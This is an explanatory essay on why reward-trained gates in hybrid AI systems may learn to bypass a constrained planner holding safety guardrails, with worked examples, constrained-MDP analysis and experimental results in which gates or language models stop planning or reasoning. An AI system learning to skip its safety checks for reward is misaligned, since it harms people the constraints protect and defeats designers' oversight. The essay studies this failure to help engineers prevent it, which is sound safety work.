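# Incentives for learned policies and gating networks to avoid invoking constrained planning

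## Reactive policies, constrained planners and the gate between them

Robots and other AI systems that act in the world can choose an action in two ways. A reactive policy is a trained network that maps the current situation straight to an action, without search. A planner uses a predictive model to try out sequences of actions before the system commits to one. The planner is slower but usually better in unfamiliar situations, where the reactive policy often fails. Engineers combine the two by letting the reactive policy act by default and having the planner take over when the policy looks unreliable. The gate is whatever decides at each step which of them acts. Each handover from the reactive policy to the planner is called an invocation.

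The planner is also a natural place for safety rules, because it predicts where a course of action leads and can reject or penalise a plan that would break a stated constraint. A planner that does this is called a constrained planner. A reactive policy makes no such prediction and has no plan to check. In a system built this way, the constraints apply only when the gate invokes the planner, so the gate is part of the safety mechanism even if nobody designed it to be.

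### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is just a number. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, a study of switching between a reactive policy and a planner, write the quantity that training maximises as

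J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, γ is a discount factor below 1, and E denotes the average over possible runs. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and camera image, the actions its steering commands, and the reward minus one for every minute until the parcel arrives. Anything the reward leaves out, such as a scratched car door, does not enter the sum, and training on that sum does nothing to prevent it.

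### Two modes of acting

The best-known design that combines the two ways of acting is in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper by Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, Meta. The paper proposes an architecture that had not been built as a working system. The architecture's main parts are a perception module that estimates the state of the world, a world model that predicts future states, a cost module that scores how bad each state is, and an actor that produces actions.

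In Mode-1, the reactive mode, perception produces a state s[0] and a policy module turns it directly into an action, a[0] = A(s[0]). Neither the world model nor the cost module affects this choice, although the cost module computes the cost of the current state and stores it in memory for later training. A Mode-1 system may therefore record that it is in a bad state without that record affecting the action it takes.

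Mode-2 is the planning mode, and it runs as a loop:

1. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
2. The world model predicts the states that would follow, s[1] to s[T].
3. The cost module scores every predicted state, and the total C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]) is the cost of the plan.
4. The actor changes the sequence to lower that total and repeats the prediction until the cost stops falling.
5. The system carries out only the first action, or the first few, then observes the world again and starts over.

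Control engineers have used this scheme for decades under the name model-predictive control, but here the system learns its world model and part of its cost function from data.

LeCun calls Mode-2 "onerous" because the proposed agent has a single world model, which can serve only one task at a time, whereas many policy modules can run at once. He therefore adds a third process, which moves skills from the slow Mode-2 to the fast Mode-1. The system plans in Mode-2 and obtains a good action ǎ[t] for each step. Training then adjusts the policy module to shrink the difference between ǎ[t] and its own output A(s[t]). Afterwards the policy module can act alone or give the planner a good first guess. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, lecture slides from April 2022, LeCun (2022) describes this as "compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1". Training a reactive policy to copy a planner's actions is generally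 called distillation. Labiosa and Hanna train their reactive policy this way, using planner runs from half of their tasks.

Distillation trains a policy to copy a planner's actions without the calculation that produced them. If the planner always went around a school yard because a constraint forbade crossing it, the distilled policy will probably go around that yard too. But if this learned behavior generalizes poorly to a different yard, the policy has no cost term to penalize the mistake.

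### Where the guardrails sit

LeCun divides the cost module into a trainable critic, which estimates future costs, and a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which holds the agent's basic drives. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of terms, IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s), some of which can be safety guardrails. LeCun insists that learning must never alter the intrinsic cost, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. He also worries that a controller with too much freedom to change the weights uᵢ could make the drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails".

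Later slides show the placement of guardrails more clearly. In *World Models*, a lecture given at Brown University on 1 April, LeCun (2026) draws a "guardrail objective" beside the task objective, with both feeding the search for an action sequence. The diagram for multi-step planning puts guardrail costs at each predicted step, and the hierarchical version repeats them at every level of abstraction. LeCun contrasts this with action prediction, which maps state to action and, he says, has "no way to imagine the effect of actions".

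The idea has attracted investment. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that had raised over $1 billion by the time he lectured at Brown University, according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). AMI Labs says on its website that it aims to build systems that "are controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". It lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses.

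It is somewhat unclear how strict these guardrails are. "Subject to" suggests a hard constraint, under which the planner rejects any plan that breaks the rule. A weighted sum of costs suggests a penalty, which a large enough gain on the task can outweigh. The difference matters a great deal inside the planner, but both versions work by changing which plan the search selects, so neither has any effect when the system acts without the planner. Making the guardrail terms immutable prevents training from changing their content, but it does not set a minimum for how often the system consults them.

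### What decides when to plan

The 2022 paper gives overall control of the agent to a module called the configurator, which sets subgoals and adjusts the other modules for the task. LeCun concedes that it is "the most mysterious" part of the proposal. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) is more definite about switching. It proposes a controller named System M, which reads internal signals such as prediction error and uncertainty and "dictates when to explore, when to plan, and when to act". This gate stays fixed for the agent's whole life, but an outer loop, modelled on evolution, simulates many such lives and tunes the parameters that specify System M to improve a fitness score. Both designs are still blueprints. Dupoux and colleagues observe that System M depends on well-calibrated signals, and they suggest that controlling such agents may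 require auditing it and being able to constrain it.

Most gates read an uncertainty signal, a number meant to show how unreliable the reactive policy is in the current situation. A common recipe is to train several copies of the policy and measure how much they disagree. Labiosa and Hanna use four networks. For continuous actions, their signal is the variance of the four outputs, summed over the dimensions of the action:

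u(s) = Σⱼ Varᵢ[μᵢⱼ]

where μᵢⱼ is the value that network i proposes for dimension j. Copies that saw similar situations in training tend to agree there and to scatter elsewhere, so a high u(s) suggests unfamiliar ground. It is a measure of disagreement, though, and four networks can agree on something dangerous.

Existing gates come in roughly three forms. In the simplest, a fixed rule compares a learned signal with a threshold. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a gate for robot arms. A learned value estimates how far the reactive policy is from finishing its task. When its three-frame average exceeds the threshold, a planner searches a world model for a short correction before returning control to the policy. The threshold follows a hand-chosen curve that starts high because the value is high at the start of even a successful run. On ten simulated tabletop tasks,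 the success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The planner looks only for progress on the task and has no safety constraint, although Crosby and colleagues point out that control theory mostly uses such overrides to enforce safety. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), a system for laboratory robots, is closer to that safety use. It sets its thresholds from the variance seen in successful runs and switches to a safety backup controller when the disagreement stays high for long enough.

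In other systems the gate is a separate trained network. The one in Labiosa and Hanna receives the uncertainty signal, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and a short history of all three. Reinforcement learning trains it to choose between one reactive step and a plan with a short, medium or long horizon. In *Act, Think or Abstain*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) instead train a small network on labelled examples to choose whether a robot acts, reasons first or stops. The large model that supplies the network's inputs stays frozen. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes a commercial example, a router that sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as users switching models, preference rates and measured correctness.

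The third form has no separate gate, because a single model writes a "think" or "do not think" token and continues accordingly. *OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2025) taught a robot model to do this from demonstrations in which the moments that call for reasoning were labelled. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to make the choice. Commercial models now work similarly, and Anthropic's developer documentation page *Adaptive thinking* says that the model "decides for itself whether to think and how much". These language models illustrate the gate but not the constrained planner, because written reasoning is not a search through a world model with guardrail costs.

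The three forms differ in how much of the switch lies within reach of training.

| Form of gate | What training can change | What the designer sets by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold on a learned signal | The reactive policy and the signal | The threshold and any smoothing of the signal |
| Separate trained network | The reactive policy, the signal, and the step from signal to decision | The inputs to the network and its training objective |
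| Mode token written by the model | The policy and the decision together, in one set of weights | The training objective and the examples |

If further training lowers the signal, the planner runs less often even though the threshold has not changed.

Whether the decision is trained on labels or on reward also matters. The gates of Izzo and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues learn from labels, so they aren't directly trained to avoid a planner or reasoning step that lowers reward. In Labiosa and Hanna's system and in Fang and colleagues' system, reward directly shapes the decision.

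### Two costs of calling the planner

A call to a constrained planner can lower the return by taking time and by ruling out a faster route. Suppose the delivery robot loses one point per minute. Each planner call takes half a minute, which lowers the return by half a point. The road to the customer takes nine minutes and a short cut across a school yard takes six, but the planner's constraint forbids the yard, so the robot loses another three points by taking the road.

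A reactive policy trained only on delivery time takes the short cut and scores −6. A planner without constraints would find the same route but score −6.5, because calling it uses time or computation that takes off half a point. The constrained planner goes by road and scores −9.5, losing another three points of task reward because it obeys its safety constraints. That would still be much the better score if roadworks left the reactive policy circling for twenty minutes.

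Constrained planning can slow a system in two ways. Every call to the planner takes computing time, which faster hardware reduces. The resulting route also takes longer, but only when the constraint rules out the quickest one, and faster hardware can't remove that delay.

Researchers have studied the time that planning takes far more than the points lost by obeying constraints. In Labiosa and Hanna's experiments, every action takes one unit of time, and a plan of k steps takes a further αk, with α normally 0.5. Ten reactive steps thus take 10 units, and a ten-step plan takes 15. The difference is all computing time, because their planner has no safety constraints to obey. Most experiments on learned gates also leave out such constraints, so evidence that a gate learns to save time is only indirect evidence about what it would do to save the three points lost by going round the yard.

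LeCun does not propose training a gate on reward, and the 2026 slides advise researchers to prefer planning to reinforcement learning. But other designers already train gates this way, and the architecture does not rule it out. If the constraints apply only inside the planner, how does training affect the gate's decision to call it?

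## Why a gate trained on reward can learn to skip the planner

Training on reward makes a gate more likely to call the planner where calls have raised the reward and less likely where they have lowered it. If obeying the constraints lowers the reward, and the reward leaves out the harm that the constraints prevent, skipping the planner earns more reward. The argument builds on an older theory of when thinking is worth the time it takes.

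### When a computation is worth its cost

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the standard theory, rational metareasoning, in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. An agent has a current best action, and it can either take that action or compute further. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives the value of a computation S as

V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|)

where Δ(S) is the improvement in the agent's choice of action and TC(|S|) is the cost of the time that S takes. The ideal agent keeps performing the most valuable computation available until all of them have negative value, and then it acts. Computing is a waste if the time costs more than the improvement, or if no possible result would change the action.

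Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, turned this into a decision problem with its own states and rewards. Each computation costs a fixed amount c, and stopping pays the estimated value of the best action. A rule for when to compute is then worth

V = E[ −cN + maxᵢ μᵢ ]

where N is the number of computations before stopping and μᵢ is the final estimate of the value of action i. Hay and colleagues prove that the best rule performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. If knowing everything would improve a decision by 1 point and each computation costs 0.5, the ceiling is two computations. At a cost of 0.05 it is twenty.

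In this model, computation that carries no penalty cannot lower the expected value of the agent's best option, because the agent can still take the action it would have taken anyway. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states the underlying assumption that computations have "no external effects" and that their only direct effect on reward is to reduce it. Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) kept this assumption in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, where they trained a gate to minimise task loss plus a penalty for computation, with no term for constraints.

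Calling a constrained planner can lower the reward even if computation carries no penalty, because the constraints rule out some actions, such as the short cut across the school yard.

A gate can also call the planner too rarely for reasons unrelated to constraints. Hay and colleagues show that an agent tends to stop computing too early if it judges each computation as though it were the last, because it often takes several computations to change a decision. A low rate of planner calls is therefore weak evidence that a gate has learned to avoid constraints.

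### How a fee moves a threshold

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a related problem and shows how far a price can shift the point at which an agent seeks help. In the model, an AI agent lacks information that its task requires. It can search old records for it or ask a human who is only available some of the time.

In one numerical example, each period of delay deducts 1 point, each search deducts 0.1, and each answer from the human, who is available half the time, deducts 1. The records have a 60% chance of containing the information, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the information. Wang and colleagues calculate how many failed searches the agent should accept before asking the human, given the penalty for submitting a question.

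| Fee for submitting a question | Failed searches before the optimal agent asks |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

By the sixth search, the chance of success has fallen to about 2%. The agent still searches because a success would save it the 60-point penalty for asking. That penalty alone moves the threshold, without any aversion to asking.

This delay is sensible if the fee reflects how much an interruption actually burdens the person. The human in the model never forbids anything, so the fee resembles a penalty for the compute used by a planner call more than the reward lost by obeying the planner's constraints. The example only shows that an optimal agent will accept poor alternatives to avoid a large enough fee.

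### Adding the constraint price and the harm

Consider a single situation in which the gate must choose. Let R be the expected reward if the reactive policy acts, and P the expected reward if the planner acts without constraints. The constraint price K is the task reward that the planner gives up by obeying its safety constraints, so the constrained planner earns P − K. The compute cost of the call is c. Let H be the expected harm that the planner prevents, in the same units as the reward, and let w be the share of that harm that shows up in the gate's reward. A gate that maximises its own reward calls the planner when

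(P − R) − K − c + wH > 0

The designer cares about all of the harm and wants a call when

(P − R) − K − c + H > 0

The two tests differ only in w. If w is below 1, the gate's reward can favour skipping a call that the designer would want, given the harm the planner prevents. This leads to under-invocation, where the gate calls the planner too rarely.

Suppose R = 10, P = 11, K = 3 and c = 0.5. The reactive policy has a 2% chance of causing an accident that the designer values at −500 points, so H = 0.02 × 500 = 10. For the designer, calling the planner is worth 1 − 3 − 0.5 + 10 = 7.5. For a gate whose reward leaves out accidents (w = 0), the same call is worth −2.5. The gate calls the planner only if w exceeds 2.5/10, or 0.25.

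If computation carried no penalty, the gate's value for calling the planner would rise only from −2.5 to −2. The remaining shortfall comes from the constraint. In the model of Hay and colleagues, by contrast, reducing the penalty for computation eventually removes any reason to stop early.

The share w also determines how dangerous a situation must be before the gate calls the planner. The table varies the probability of the 500-point accident and keeps the other numbers fixed.

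| Share of harm in the gate's reward (w) | Accident probability above which the gate calls | The same, with free computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the designer's test) | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 4% |
| 0 | Never | Never |

With w = 0.1, the gate skips the planner whenever the accident probability is between 0.5% and 5%, although the designer would want the planner called every time.

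A gate with w = 0 can still appear to work correctly. If the robot is lost and the reactive policy would earn only 4 points, calling the planner is worth 11 − 4 − 3 − 0.5 = +3.5 even without counting harm, so the gate calls it. The gate under-invokes the planner when the reactive policy is good at the task but dangerous. A test that only checks whether the planner takes over when the policy is failing would miss this.

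Some skipped calls are harmless. If the reactive policy has learned to take the safe road by itself, it earns 8 points, the same as the constrained planner, and causes no accidents for the planner to prevent. Calling the planner would then only use computing time, which lowers both the gate's reward and the value to the designer by 0.5.

### Where the missing harm goes

Several things can make w fall below 1. The harm may affect someone whose losses the reward doesn't record, or the sensors may miss it. The harm may also come late. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a harm that arrives 200 steps after the decision counts for 13% of its size. In the worked example, that is too little to make the gate call the planner, even though the reward records the accident in full when it happens.

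Designers sometimes deliberately include the harm in the reward. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) trained a gate that decides when a simulated six-rotor drone should abandon its mission and release a parachute. The gate loses 1 point if the drone leaves its permitted airspace and α points if it releases the parachute. If the parachute always works in time, and ignoring discounting, the best gate releases it when the drone's chance of otherwise leaving the airspace exceeds α. Lazarus and colleagues note that a larger α means fewer interrupted missions and less safety. So even when the reward includes the harm, the penalty for intervening determines how much risk the gate tolerates, but here the designer sets that penalty openly.

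### How training finds the gap

A gate can end up skipping the planner without representing the constraints or the harm. Let q be the probability that it calls the planner in the situation above. Its expected reward is

J(q) = q(P − K − c) + (1 − q)(R − wH)

and the slope of J with respect to q is

dJ/dq = (P − R) − K − c + wH

Reinforcement learning estimates how J changes with q, the probability that the gate calls the planner, by comparing the rewards that follow calls with the rewards that follow skipped calls. It then adjusts q in the direction that raises J. With w = 0, a gate that calls the planner half the time earns 8.75 points on average and a gate that never calls it earns 10, so training pushes q towards zero.

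The process also becomes harder to reverse as q falls, because the planner runs less often and training provides less evidence about the value of calling it. If a later version of the planner finds better safe routes, the gate may take a long time to adjust.

### Harms too rare to learn from

Suppose now that the reward counts every accident in full, so w = 1, but that accidents are rarer and worse. The probability is 1 in 1,000 and the cost is 10,000 points, which leaves H at 10. The gate skips the planner in this situation 500 times during training. The chance that no accident happens is

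0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

In about 61% of training runs, the measured harm is zero, and the estimated value of a call is −2.5 when the true value is +7.5. Roughly 30% of runs contain exactly one accident, which makes the measured harm 20 points per skipped call, twice the true figure. The estimate is correct on average over many training runs, but an engineer who trains and deploys a single gate will more likely than not have one whose training run contained no accidents. A run would need about 3,000 skipped calls to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

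Only skipped calls count towards that total, because the accident doesn't happen when the planner is in control. The gate therefore learns about the harm only by skipping the planner and risking the accident, so it learns slowly if it usually calls the planner. It can take that risk safely in simulation, provided that the simulator includes the accident. A trained network may also generalise from similar accidents elsewhere, so the calculation is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

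Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that samples of extreme events are scarce and often require risky or expensive exploration. Their method fits a statistical model to the tail of the cost distribution and replays extreme cases more often during training. The same shortage affects training directly on the worst outcomes. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), a paper on financial hedging, considers an objective that depends on the worst 0.1% of losses, so only about 100 of 100,000 simulated outcomes directly determine it.

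### The argument and its premises

The argument has five premises:

1. The system does not plan at every step, so a gate decides when the planner runs.
2. Training on reward changes the gate, or the uncertainty signal that the gate reads.
3. The safety constraints apply only inside the planner, and in some situations obeying them costs task reward.
4. Training is effective enough to find a gate that earns more reward, if there is one.
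5. The reward, as the gate experiences it in training, contains less than the full harm that the planner prevents.

If all five premises hold, and the missing harm is large enough to change the sign of the gate's test, training will produce a gate that skips planner calls the designer would want. None of the premises is about motives. Each premise can fail, and a designer can try to make it fail.

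The system could always plan, which is close to LeCun's advice to prefer planning to reinforcement learning. In the 2026 slides, the one exception is that reinforcement learning may adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. A system that planned at every step would have no gate to train, so the argument would not apply to it.

Planning at every step takes a lot of computation, which is why LeCun's architecture has a reactive mode. In the 2022 paper, the critic also predicts long-term outcomes "with minimal use of the onerous world model". Faster hardware may make constant planning practical for some robots, but some form of gate seems hard to avoid for a system that has to react within milliseconds or handle many tasks at once.

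Using a hand-set threshold as the gate prevents training from directly teaching the gate to skip the planner. But training can still change the signal that the threshold is applied to and the situations that the system gets into, so a fixed rule protects the planner's role only to the extent that its inputs stay reliable.

Engineers also have reasons to reduce the number of takeovers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) pairs a learning policy with a recovery policy that takes over whenever the robot enters a set of risky states. Returning control to the learner as soon as the robot leaves those states can cause frequent switching, which hinders exploration and slows learning. The design therefore waits until the learner can go for some time without another takeover. The delay need not make the robot less safe. The drawbacks of interventions can influence a fixed rule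 through the people who write it, but unlike a training algorithm, those people can consider harms that the reward omits.

A constraint can never increase the task reward of an ideal planner, because the best plan in a restricted set is at most as good as the best plan overall. K, the task reward lost to the constraint, is therefore zero or positive. It is often zero, for instance when the quickest route is also safe, but it is positive whenever the constraint rules out every best plan. A real planner with a flawed world model is a partial exception, because the constraint might raise its actual reward by keeping it away from plans that only look good in the model.

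**Training might not find the better gate.** Reinforcement learning is unreliable and can produce a gate that calls the planner too often or too rarely. In Lazarus and colleagues' drone experiments, the gate at first released the parachute in every episode. This was partly because a single random release during exploration ended the mission, so the gate rarely experienced a successful flight. They fixed this by starting the training from flights under a simple hand-written rule. A poorly trained gate may thus call the planner too often. Better training removes this accidental protection against skipping the planner, so engineers can't count on it as their methods improve.

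If the gate's training included the safety constraints, w could be close to 1 and the gap would shrink. This is the most promising objection, and it requires a different kind of constraint.

### Constraints on plans and constraints on behaviour

The standard framework for reinforcement learning with safety limits is the constrained Markov decision process, which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the problem as

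maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here c(s, a) is a safety cost, separate from both the reward and the compute cost, and d is the most safety cost that the system may incur on average. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the constraints "restrict the set of allowable policies". The policy π is whatever produces the actions, which in a system with a gate is the reactive policy, the planner and the gate together.

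A constraint inside the planner is much narrower than a limit on the whole system, because it only restricts the plans that the planner returns. Suppose that each crossing of the school yard has a safety cost of 1 and that the planner never allows one. If the reactive policy always crosses and the gate calls the planner on a fraction q of deliveries, the average cost is 1 − q per delivery. At q = 0, the robot crosses the yard every time without breaking the planner's constraint, because the planner returns no plans. A limit of d = 0.05 on the whole system's average cost would require the gate to call the planner on at least 95% of deliveries.

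Algorithms often enforce the system-wide limit by multiplying the safety cost c by a weight λ and training on the adjusted reward r − λc. After each round, they raise λ if the measured cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the "price" of violating the constraint.

The multiplier λ plays the same role as w. In the earlier example, skipping the planner gains 2.5 points and carries a 2% risk of an accident. Suppose each accident counts as 1 toward the safety limit, and the designer allows an average of 0.005 accidents per decision. The best gate then calls the planner 75% of the time, and λ settles at 125, where the expected penalty for skipping (0.02 × 125 = 2.5) equals the gain. Since the designer values an accident at −500 points, λ = 125 corresponds to w = 0.25, the same threshold as before.

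Even a gate that solves the constrained problem perfectly skips the planner as often as the limit permits. With d = 0.02, it would never call the planner. The designer has to choose a limit that reflects the real harm, and a limit on average cost may not be enough. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost while still exceeding it frequently in individual runs. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, a limit that must hold at every step. Such limits are difficult to learn, and engineers often enforce them with a separate filter on the system's actions.

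Rare harms are a problem here too. If 500 skipped calls happen to produce no accident, the measured harm is zero, which is below any positive limit. The algorithm then lowers λ, which reduces the penalty for skipping the planner.

Another approach is to make the penalty so large that no optimal gate would risk it. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how large it has to be. Their gate switches between an untrusted controller and a safety controller for simulated vehicles and aircraft. In one version it earns a point for every step under the untrusted controller, so the reward directly favours not calling for safety. For a system without randomness, they prove that the best gate is safe, provided that a safe gate exists, if every unsafe state carries a reward of

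−r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

where r_max is the largest reward for a single step and n is the number of states. In the experiments, n is instead the maximum number of steps in a run. With their discount factor of 0.995 and runs of 400 steps, the penalty comes to about 1,500 times the largest one-step reward.

If chance plays a part, the formula also divides by the probability of the least likely path of length n, so the penalty grows as the route to harm becomes rarer. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty would be about 1.5 million times the largest one-step reward and would hardly ever occur during training.

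The proof covers the best possible gate, which training may not find. Miller and colleagues therefore tested their gates after every round of training and picked the best performer among those that had stayed safe. The selected gates had no safety violations in the reported scenarios. This is good evidence that reward training doesn't inevitably produce an unsafe gate, at least when the designer can list the unsafe states, penalize them heavily and discard the gates that fail.

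Outside a simulator, it is often hard to list the unsafe states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) addresses cases where nobody can specify the safety cost by hand, so the system has to learn an estimate of it, ĉ(s, a). Errors in this estimate can make a gate trained on it unsafe. If ĉ wrongly gives the school yard a cost of zero in the evening, the gate may leave the reactive policy in charge there, and the robot could cross the yard even if the planner has a correct rule against crossing it at any hour.

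## What learned gates have done in experiments

Gates that lose reward for computing have mostly learned to compute less. The first examples came from two DeepMind projects in 2017, both using simulated spaceships. In the metacontroller of Hamrick and colleagues, a ship had to reach its mothership past up to five planets with a single burst of thrust. The gate could first try out up to ten bursts in a predictive model, with a fixed penalty per trial. With five planets, an agent that never ran trials had an average loss of 0.583, against 0.068 for one that ran them in a perfect model. The gate still ran fewer trials as the penalty rose. *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) let the ship fire several times and penalized only the gate for trials, while the network that chose the thrust learned only from fuel use and final distance. As the penalty rose,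 the number of trials fell smoothly to zero and the ship flew worse. The gate's reward combined flying errors with the penalty for trials, so when the penalty was high enough, skipping trials increased its reward despite the worse flying.

### A price on planning time

Labiosa and Hanna studied the choice between a reactive policy and a planner in more detail. As noted earlier, their reward counts only time, so a reactive step earns −1 and a plan of k steps earns

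r = −αk − k

where αk is the computing time. With α at its usual value of 0.5, a ten-step plan pays only if the reactive policy would need more than 15 steps to get equally far.

The experiments used five simulated environments: a box-pushing puzzle, a room with a key and a locked door, a robot arm that reaches around obstacles, a maze, and a navigation task with continuous movement. Each had 20 tasks, and the reactive policy had learned to copy the planner on half of them. The planner ran A*, a standard search algorithm, on a perfect model of the environment. The system then carried out the whole plan without checking it along the way.

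The gate never sees the environment itself. Labiosa and Hanna reasoned that a gate reading the raw state would go wrong in the same unfamiliar places as the reactive policy, so they gave it the uncertainty signal and a few facts about progress instead. For continuous movements, the signal is the variance described earlier. For discrete moves, it is the entropy of the four networks' average prediction,

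u(s) = −Σⱼ P̄(j) log P̄(j)

where P̄(j) is the average probability that the networks give to move j. If all four are certain of the same move, u is 0. If two are certain of "left" and two of "right", it is log 2, or about 0.69. It would be just as high if every network gave each move a 50% chance, so this version of the signal mixes disagreement between the networks with doubt inside each one.

Labiosa and Hanna trained the gate 30 times in each environment, from different random starting points, and tested every trained gate on 300 runs.

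| Environment | Return with the learned gate | Always reactive | Best fixed plan length | Gate decisions that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 | 44% |
| Key and door | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 | 24% |
| Robot arm | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | 20% |

The learned gate beat every fixed strategy, though only narrowly in the key-and-door and navigation tasks. The last column counts decisions, not steps, and one decision to plan can commit the system to 15 steps.

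Box pushing is the most interesting case for safety because it is the only environment where a mistake can be permanent. A box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, and the task fails. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that the gate learned to avoid reactive steps and short plans where an error would make the task fail. The gate's reward fully reflects this damage, so the result fits the prediction that a gate will call the planner to avoid harms it is penalised for.

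They also retrained the gate with one input missing at a time. Without the uncertainty signal, the average return fell from −24.1 to −36.8. Almost four fifths of that loss came from box pushing, where the return dropped to −73.9. Removing the history of recent observations instead caused a larger drop in the average, to −43.5. In the maze, navigation and key-and-door tasks, the gate still did fairly well without the uncertainty signal, probably because the history and the distance to the goal showed when the reactive policy was stuck.

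All of these inputs indicate how well the policy is doing the task. A reactive policy that moves confidently towards the goal through a forbidden area would produce low uncertainty and a steadily shrinking distance, and this gate learns to leave the policy in charge under those conditions.

When Labiosa and Hanna raised α, the gate called the planner less often. In some cases it relied on the reactive policy in unfamiliar tasks, even though the policy chose worse actions there, because the time saved on planning outweighed the time lost to those actions. The mix of short, medium and long plans stayed roughly constant, so the gate cut back on planning in general, not just on long plans. This is not under-invocation in the sense used here, because the designers wanted the system to reach its goal quickly, and the reward measured exactly that and omitted no harm.

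A gate can also plan less when the penalty for planning stays the same. When Labiosa and Hanna added a little randomness to the effects of actions, the share of reactive decisions rose from about 45% to 70%, and long plans fell from about 20% of decisions to 5%. Long plans had become less useful because the system carries them out without new observations, so errors build up. Anyone who sees a gate call the planner less often would need to rule out explanations like this one before attributing the change to the penalty.

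### When the planner trains its replacement

In most of these experiments the reactive policy stayed fixed. Labiosa and Hanna also trained the policy and the gate together in the three environments that were cheapest to run: box pushing, the key and door, and the maze. The training was a loop:

1. The gate chose between the reactive policy and the planner as usual.
2. Whenever the planner ran, the system stored the situations and the planner's actions in a buffer of 10,000 examples.
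3. After every 2,048 steps, all four reactive networks trained on the buffer to copy the planner.
4. The gate continued its own training with the improved networks.

The four networks came to agree in situations where they had once disagreed, the uncertainty signal fell, and the gate called the planner less and less. By the end, the gate had stopped calling the planner in all three environments.

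This disuse of the planner looks harmless. The signal fell because the reactive policy had become better, and Labiosa and Hanna describe the end point as the optimal strategy. Because the tasks kept recurring and the reward measured only time, the planner could no longer improve the results.

But the experiment shows that ordinary training can completely remove a planner from use, even when there is no constraint to avoid. Calls to the planner also supply the policy's training data, so the policy gets no new examples once the calls stop. If the system later met a new kind of situation, it would return to planning only if the uncertainty signal rose again and the gate responded. Labiosa and Hanna leave to future work the related question of whether the gate could keep up with a reactive policy that gets worse, for example because it forgets old tasks. Their results therefore show that planning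 declines as the policy improves, but not whether it returns when needed.

### Language models that stop thinking

When a language model acts as its own gate, the mode token at the start of its reply decides whether it writes out its reasoning first or answers directly. Researchers often train this choice with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times. Each time, it draws the mode token at random according to its current probabilities.
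2. A checker scores the answers, for instance with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The advantage of answer i is A[i] = (r[i] − mean) / spread, where r[i] is its score and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.
4. Training makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely. The mode token is simply the first of these tokens.

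*AdaThinking-E* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a model that answers questions about documents and charts. The model first learned both modes from examples, but during reinforcement learning it soon began answering every question, however hard, without thinking.

They attribute this to the way GRPO assigns credit. GRPO divides each token's weight by the length of the answer, so each token in a short answer counts for more. Suppose that a direct answer has 20 tokens, an answer with reasoning has 1,000, and both are correct. Both have the same advantage, but the mode token has a weight of 1/20 in the first and 1/1,000 in the second, so training reinforces "answer directly" 50 times as strongly as "think".

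Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same division also makes the penalty for a wrong direct answer 50 times stronger, which should push the model towards thinking on questions that require it. Two features of the set-up probably contributed to the collapse. Before reinforcement learning, the model thought on only about 10% of questions in two benchmarks, and at that rate a group of 16 answers contains one or two examples of thinking. Thinking also helped little on many document questions. On one benchmark of simple lookups, the finished model scored 96.3% when forced to answer directly and 95.1% when forced to think.

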